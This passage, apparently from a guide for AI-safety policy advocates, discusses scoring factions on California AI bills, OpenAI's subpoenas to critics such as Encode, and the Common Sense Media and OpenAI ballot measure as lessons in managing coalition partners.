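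The sums are a poor guide to whether either bill would pass. The disclosure bill scores 0, yet SB 53, which contained essentially the same measures, became law. Adding research money to a release limit raises the score from −4 to −3 because Hugging Face's +1 for the money and −1 for the limit cancel out, but Hugging Face would probably welcome the money and keep opposing the limit.

Adding up the scores also treats every faction as equally powerful. A newsletter writer counts for as much as a trade group with lobbyists, and the table leaves out the governor. Members of a faction also don't always act together. CDT, for example, differed with other progressive groups over release limits.

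The table is more useful for deciding whom to call. For the disclosure bill, the advocate should call the factions with zeros on all three measures, starting with EFF and the open-weight researchers. Both have said enough about related questions for the advocate to ask them something specific. For the release limit, the advocate should ask the five opponents whether any test result would change their minds. If they all say no, another redraft will probably not help.

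### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A partnership can also make an organisation a target. After Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its restructuring, Encode, which was not a party to the case, filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI responded by subpoenaing documents from Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

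Calvin published his account after Newsom signed SB 53. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces it along with OpenAI's reply and the text of the demands. Several of the nine requests concerned Musk and possible coordination with him. Others covered all of Encode's funding sources and every document about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI. Calvin refused to hand over his private communications and says OpenAI never answered his objection.

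Johnston and The Midas Project received similar demands. He says complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had spoken to about the restructuring. Landymore cites an NBC News report that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called this a routine step in litigation. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding its critics, and that lawyers normally start with broad requests and negotiate them down. The company's lawyer Ann O'Leary also talked about exposing conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

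That explanation is plausible for the questions to Encode about Musk, since Encode had taken a side in his case, but much weaker for the rest. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who worked with some of the groups, pointed out that The Midas Project, Eko and the legal group LASST had filed no brief in Musk's case. All three had campaigned against the restructuring. He also noted that Encode's brief already disclosed who funded it. Both Page and thezvi are critics of OpenAI, but the published text of the requests supports their main complaint.

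The demands burdened even groups that handed over little. Encode had only three full-time staff at the time. Johnston later said insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after the news coverage. Partners should therefore decide in advance who would pay for a lawyer, disclose their funding where they can, and assume that an opponent may ask for their emails to each other.

No joint response from digital-rights groups is known. Eko was itself a target. Some individuals who usually disagree with safety advocates did object, including Jeremy Howard, whom thezvi calls no friend of theirs. Howard told Kwon that the documents didn't support Kwon's account.

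There was no joint response, whereas EFF, the ACLU and others filed briefs for Anthropic about five months later. The reason may be that the Pentagon is part of the state and OpenAI is not, or that nobody organised a letter. A demand for a non-profit's donors and private contacts raises questions about freedom of association, so an advocate who receives one could reasonably ask those groups for help.

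### How a partner's gain becomes another's loss

The clearest failed partnership of this period was about children's use of chatbots, but an AI safety bill could fail in the same way. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill on children's chatbot use. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then prepared competing ballot measures.

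On 9 January 2026 they merged them. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. It would require companies to use technology to identify children, give parents controls, stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence and drop advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media had turned a powerful opponent into a partner within three months of the veto.

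But it lost other allies because of the deal. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that online-safety groups objected because they thought the protections were insufficient. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined a coalition letter that told OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) says the measure would have made narrow protections permanent, limited families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for harms it was responsible for. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

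Common Sense Media says it wrote the measure, so it isn't clear which terms were concessions to OpenAI. The other groups objected to OpenAI's role as well as the text, so better drafting might not have brought them back. The warning sign was that these groups had no chance to respond until the proposal was finished. Before accepting a new partner's clause, an advocate should show it to the existing partners, and this should happen before anyone announces a deal.

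Company money caused another problem. An online encyclopedia entry, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, cites reporting that the first emails asking child-safety groups for support did not disclose OpenAI's involvement. It adds that the sponsors put the measure on hold after meeting with its opponents in February and turned to the Legislature instead. The entry is a weak source, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a position for money. Still, a coalition's invitation should name its funders, and a group that asks who they are and gets no answer has good reason to decline.

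### Other early signs of failure

Some partners want their objection heard but have little interest in fixing the bill. Kwon said OpenAI never opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align it with other standards. Calvin said OpenAI asked Newsom to waive the bill's requirements for any company that works with the federal government on evaluations. Kwon noted that OpenAI was one of the few developers testing its models with CAISI, so if Calvin is right, the change would have exempted OpenAI. To find out early whether a partner wants to fix the bill, an advocate can ask them to write the replacement clause, then check who would still have to comply.

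Google and OpenAI backed the open-weights letter of July 2026 but did not join the security alliance. They are a milder case, because not joining is weaker evidence than a draft amendment would be.

Staff may also promise more than their employer will deliver. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He argued that the company could not earn trust if it seemed to be targeting "the little guy". Kwon still defended the subpoenas. Achiam's statement is good evidence that some people at OpenAI were worth talking to, but an employee who has to add that the views are their own can't commit the company to a bill. Before relying on a friendly researcher, an advocate should get a written position from whoever runs the company's policy office.

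Campaigns can also keep citing a letter after its signers have changed their minds. No clear documented case of this has come to light, but the joint statement that Mozilla and Columbia coordinated in October 2023 shows how it could happen. More than 1,800 people signed its claim that openness is "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety, and the Columbia proceedings still cited it in 2025. Many signers may well still agree with it, but they signed when open models were far less capable. A letter would be harder to misuse if it named the bill or model it concerned and gave a date after which organisers must ask the signers again.
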